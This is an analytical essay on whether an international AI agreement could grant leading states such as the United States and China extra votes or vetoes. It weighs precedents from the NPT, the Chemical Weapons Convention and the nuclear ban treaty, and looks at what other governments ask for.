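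The United States never joined the League of Nations, even though it could have blocked most decisions of the League's council. Many senators objected to a promise in the treaty itself to defend other members' territory. A veto over future decisions doesn't release a state from obligations written into the treaty. An AI treaty with a fixed cap on training runs could fail in Congress for the same reason, whatever voting rights it gave the United States.

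France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for 24 years, although it gave them the same privileges as the United States. China denounced the treaty as discriminatory for much of that time.

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention without getting a veto. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. President Bill Clinton's administration had warned that if the United States missed that date, it would lose its place on the Convention's first council and Americans would lose their chance of jobs as inspectors. This suggests that taking part can matter to a leading state even without a veto. But the following year Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection in the United States on national security grounds, although the Convention does not allow such refusals. If an AI agreement denies leading states a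 veto over inspections, they may write one into their own laws.

### The 66 organisations the United States is leaving

In a January 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them belonging to the UN (White House, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The United States had already moved in 2025 to leave the Paris climate agreement and, for the third time, UNESCO (NE Global, *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations*, 2026).

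The list of withdrawals gives only weak support to the theory that extra power keeps leading states in. It omits the Security Council, the IMF and the World Bank, where the United States can veto at least some decisions, but it also omits the IAEA and the OPCW, where the United States has one vote and can be outvoted. Most international bodies give no member special voting rights, so most withdrawals would be from such bodies even if voting rights played no part in the choice.

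Some of the bodies on the list did give the United States blocking power or extra weight. The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they take nearly all decisions by consensus, which lets any large country hold one up. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation, whose only other members are Canada and Mexico, also works mainly by consensus. At the International Tropical Timber Organization, countries that import more timber have more votes.

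The administration's own reasons for withdrawing mostly concern what the organisations do. It accused many of them of promoting "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). No voting rule would have answered that objection. The United States would be less likely to leave an AI body that it saw as protecting American security, as it presumably sees the IAEA, than one that gave it a generous veto but had a purpose the president disliked. The review of other organisations was still under way when Trump signed the memorandum.

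### What Washington and Beijing say and what they build

The United States sounds absolute in its opposition to global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office and led the American delegation in New Delhi, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI governance must be local, and that international bureaucracies would slow the technology and could help tyrants control it. The United States also opposed the UN's Global Dialogue in the Security Council the day before its launch in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

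The United States has been less absolute in practice. It signed the New Delhi summit declaration, along with China, the EU and every G7 country, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. It also sent working-level officials to the first session of the UN dialogue in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). It has built its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI hardware and rare earths. Pax Silica began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration and had 24 signatories by the following summer, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands.

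None of these commitments binds the United States or lets other governments inspect anything. The same is true of its domestic rules. In an executive order of June 2026, the government asked developers for up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release, but compliance is voluntary and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Under an international agreement with compulsory limits, Washington would therefore have to accept from other countries the kind of limits it has declined to impose itself. Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" with Xi in November suggests that he would rather negotiate with one equal power than be one voter among many countries.

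China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, with all countries taking part as equals. A Fudan University team argues for this approach in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), criticising the idea of a closed system of rules defined by a few countries. The team warns that developing countries could be left supplying data and adopting rules made by others. The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has also declared that the UN should be the main forum.

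The World AI Cooperation Organization, China's largest initiative, is outside the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still welcomed it at the launch, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But participants in a discussion that Brookings summarised called it more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with the ten African states among its first 29 signatories.

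China accepted a single vote in that organisation, but it has vetoes at the AIIB and in the Security Council. On this evidence, it supports equal voting most readily where being outvoted would do it little harm.

The United States and China both use the language of equality to attract partners. Kratsios reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed a rule on AI exports that put India and others "in a supposed second tier". A Chinese-side commentator in Asia Times accused the United States of using the bilateral talks to lock other nations into permanent disadvantage. If the two governments agreed to reserve seats for themselves, each would have to explain to its partners why a second tier was now acceptable.

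### The case for equality and the price of insisting on it

The UN Charter rests on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", a principle that concerns consent as well as status. A treaty has authority over a state because the state consented to it. If a council can later change the rules, unequal votes make some governments' continuing consent count for more than others'. In an AI agreement, the governments with the least say would include many whose people could suffer an attack by an AI system built abroad.

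Unequal rules can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent, because ambitious states see that capability brings privileges. India made a version of this complaint about nuclear weapons. A few months after its tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended them in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He argued that India had sought "either global disarmament or equal security for all" and that the nuclear powers had offered neither. India also had security reasons for testing, above all China and Pakistan, so the inequality of the rules was at most one cause.

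Defenders of unequal rules can accept much of this and still reply that the leading states would refuse an equal treaty. If so, other governments have to choose between an unequal treaty and none. Without a treaty, the leading states would have even more power over everyone else, because nothing would limit what they build. A treaty that gives them a veto in a council would at least also bring meetings, reports and obligations.

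The strength of this reply depends on whether the leaders are bluffing. Suppose a government values an equal treaty at 10, an unequal one at 6 and no treaty at 0. If it and its allies hold out for equality, they get an equal treaty with probability *q*, the chance that the leaders give in, and otherwise no treaty. Holding out is therefore worth 10*q* on average, which is better than accepting the unequal treaty only if *q* is above 60%. If the unequal treaty would freeze today's ranking for good, the government might value it at only 3, and a probability above 30% would be enough.

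Leading states therefore have reason to exaggerate their unwillingness to join. They can also make an unequal treaty easier for other states to accept by limiting how long their extra power lasts. A time limit makes the treaty more valuable to the other states without reducing the leading states' power at the start.

### The nuclear bargain

The NPT is the largest test of whether states will accept unequal rules in exchange for something else. Its rules are unequal mainly in what they require each side to do. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets out the exchange in a few short articles.

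| | States without nuclear weapons | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Never acquire them | Never pass them on or help others get them |
| Inspections | Accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material | No compulsory safeguards |
| Peaceful technology | Have a right to it | Those able to do so help supply it |
| Disarmament | Negotiate in good faith | Negotiate in good faith, with no deadline |
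| Amendments | A majority of all parties must approve | Each of the five can block one |

Any member of the IAEA's Board can also block an amendment, so some non-nuclear states have the same power while they serve on it.

Some governments did not accept these terms at first. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968, 95 states voted in favour, four voted against and 21 abstained. The 25 states that opposed it or abstained, as listed by the IAEA, included India, Brazil, Algeria, Argentina and France. All of them except India eventually joined, and the treaty now has 191 parties.

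Such wide membership is strong evidence that states sometimes consent to unequal rules, but not that they think the rules are fair. Many joined because they had no plans to build nuclear weapons and gained from knowing that their neighbours had none. Others relied on American or Soviet protection, and some joined under pressure. Bandarra (2026) judged in *No Consensus, Again* that the NPT has been central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, while its members have found disarmament much harder.

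The nuclear states have kept part of their promise. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has just over 12,000 today. But most of the reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow at the end of the Cold War, and that process has since stopped. New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement, so the two largest arsenals have no binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

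Other members can complain every five years at a review conference, which works by consensus. The last three conferences failed to agree on a final document. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over wording on a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupied. In May 2026, the United States and Iran could not agree on how to describe Iran's conduct, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Consensus also gives the non-nuclear states a veto, but they cannot use it to force the nuclear states to disarm.

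Even without the dispute over Iran, the non-nuclear states would have gained little from the 2026 review conference. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compared successive drafts and found that they dropped references to the urgency of disarmament, a replacement for New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. A commitment to human control over nuclear weapons disappeared too. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blamed both the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks and the war in Iran.

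### A treaty on equal terms

Frustrated governments wrote their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN adopted in July 2017. It bans every party from developing, possessing or using nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and had 75 parties by the time they met to review it in late 2026. All nine states that have or probably have nuclear weapons boycotted the meeting, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, published by WSOC-TV.

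The ban treaty has not eliminated any warheads. Its supporters value it for changing what governments regard as acceptable and for helping people harmed by more than 2,000 nuclear tests. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons credited the conference with influencing a British inquiry into test veterans and an expansion of French compensation law. Both came during the conference or within about a week of it, so it can hardly have been their only cause. The parties agreed on a programme to match affected communities with donors but postponed a trust fund.

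The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which gives the five recognised nuclear powers special privileges, has 191 parties, including all five. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which applies the same rules to everyone, has 75 parties and includes none of the five. This comparison overstates the advantage of unequal terms, because the ban requires the nuclear powers to give up their weapons as well as their privileges, and they would reject that under any voting rule. But it does show that an agreement does not bind the states with the dangerous technology if they stay out. The ban's parties have not left the NPT in protest, which suggests that they still prefer a flawed bargain to none.

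An AI agreement that gave the leading states extra votes but put the same limits on everyone would be less unequal than the NPT. Letting those states keep building what the agreement forbids to others would repeat the feature of the NPT that caused most of the trouble.

### What other governments have asked for

According to Brookings, governments consulted for the UN's AI dialogue ranked help with building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group put safety first. Individual governments also prioritize capacity in their public statements.

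India hosted the February 2026 AI summit, the first in a developing economy, which brought together delegates from more than 100 countries around the theme of inclusive growth (IAPS, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). It is also funding data in more than 22 Indian languages and its own models. Brazil plans to invest 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) in AI between 2024 and 2028, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has repeatedly attacked large technology companies' control over AI.

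The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy also concentrates on skills, infrastructure and investment. The best guide to the Union's views on seats in an AI agreement is the position it has held on the Security Council since 2005. It asks for two permanent seats for Africa. It opposes the veto in principle but, like India, wants new permanent members to have it for as long as the existing ones do.

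The EU has signed both the New Delhi declaration and Pax Silica, so it has not had to choose between a broad forum and an American one. Smaller states have looked for influence outside formal votes. In July 2026, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch a purely advisory commission on AI that includes both leaders from countries such as Estonia, Namibia, Singapore and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic.

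Few of these governments have said how an AI council should vote, but nobody has yet asked them to join a body with inspectors. If asked, they might object to some voting rules. They may be asking for computers and training because those are currently on offer.

Middle powers, countries with some weight but no prospect of matching the two leaders, could get better terms by negotiating together. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the general case for such cooperation at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. This is harder in AI because the states with the most leverage have already taken sides. The Netherlands and Germany, which control steps in chip production, joined Pax Silica in June, while Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have signed up to China's organisation. Some participants in the Brookings discussion feared that the two groups would divide the debate into two camps.

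Middle powers can use their numbers to start an agreement without the leading states. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 180 days after its 65th ratification, which came before the United States or Russia had ratified. The fixed start date put pressure on the US Senate, and Russia ratified later in 1997. The treaty banning nuclear weapons also took effect without the leading states, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The main difference is that the United States and Russia had helped write the chemical convention and were already planning to destroy their stockpiles. Starting without the leading states can therefore hurry one that is hesitant, but it probably can't bring in one that rejects the agreement's whole aim.

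### What the leaders could offer in return

If most governments want AI capability more than votes, the leading states can offer it in exchange for greater voting power. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists wider access to AI's benefits as one of four tasks for international governance, along with scientific assessment, common standards and collective security. It predicts that different institutions will handle these tasks. That may be practical, but it would weaken the exchange, because a state that gets its computing capacity from one body has no reason to accept unequal votes in another unless the two agreements are linked.

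The leading states also already offer much of this without a treaty. Kratsios offered loans from several American agencies, a new World Bank fund and a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers to help developing countries use American AI. The Brookings participants thought China had done more by releasing free models than by making diplomatic promises. As long as Washington and Beijing compete for customers, a government can accept help from both without signing anything. A treaty would have to offer more help than governments can already get, or make that help more reliable.

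Other countries may value reliable access to AI models most. In the summer of 2026 the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and about two weeks later authorised its release to roughly 100 American institutions. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, pointed out that one national administration had decided who could use it. Many Pax Silica members afterwards wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. A treaty could forbid such suspensions except on stated safety grounds, with a right of appeal to the council. The leading state would give up some control over its exports in exchange for extra control over the rules.

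Sharing the technology can also defeat the purpose of an agreement. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Computing capacity is just as easy to misuse, and nobody can recall a powerful model once its files are public. Letting states use computers that an inspectorate monitors would be safer than shipping them chips, but they would then depend on whoever runs the computers.

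Britain and the United States already test advanced models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Accascina asked why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance, and proposed a small UN unit that the laboratories would invite in on similar terms. The unit's findings would be useful to a country with no AI industry, and sharing them would not spread the ability to build anything dangerous. He acknowledged that neither leading state shows much interest in opening its laboratories.

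Security guarantees are harder to trust. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the NPT, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014. A similar guarantee for AI might commit the leading states not to use AI against members' power grids or hospitals, and to help any member that suffered such an attack. Victims often struggle to prove who was behind a cyberattack, so the promise to help would probably be worth more than the promise not to attack.

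Limits on the leading states themselves would answer the main complaint about the NPT. The treaty's negotiation provides a small precedent. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage, so in 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civil nuclear plants to the IAEA as well. The offer excluded anything important to national security, but it helped win support for the treaty.

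The NPT at least contained a promise to disarm, and AI talks between the United States and China have not yet produced a comparable promise. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advised the two governments to exchange technical practices and avoid arms-control-style deals. That would make the talks easier to sustain but give the rest of the world no limit on either country. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reported that Bessent said in May that the two would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Other governments have good reason to support such a protocol, but it would restrict only what parties other than the United States and China may have, so on its own it would offer those governments less than the NPT did.
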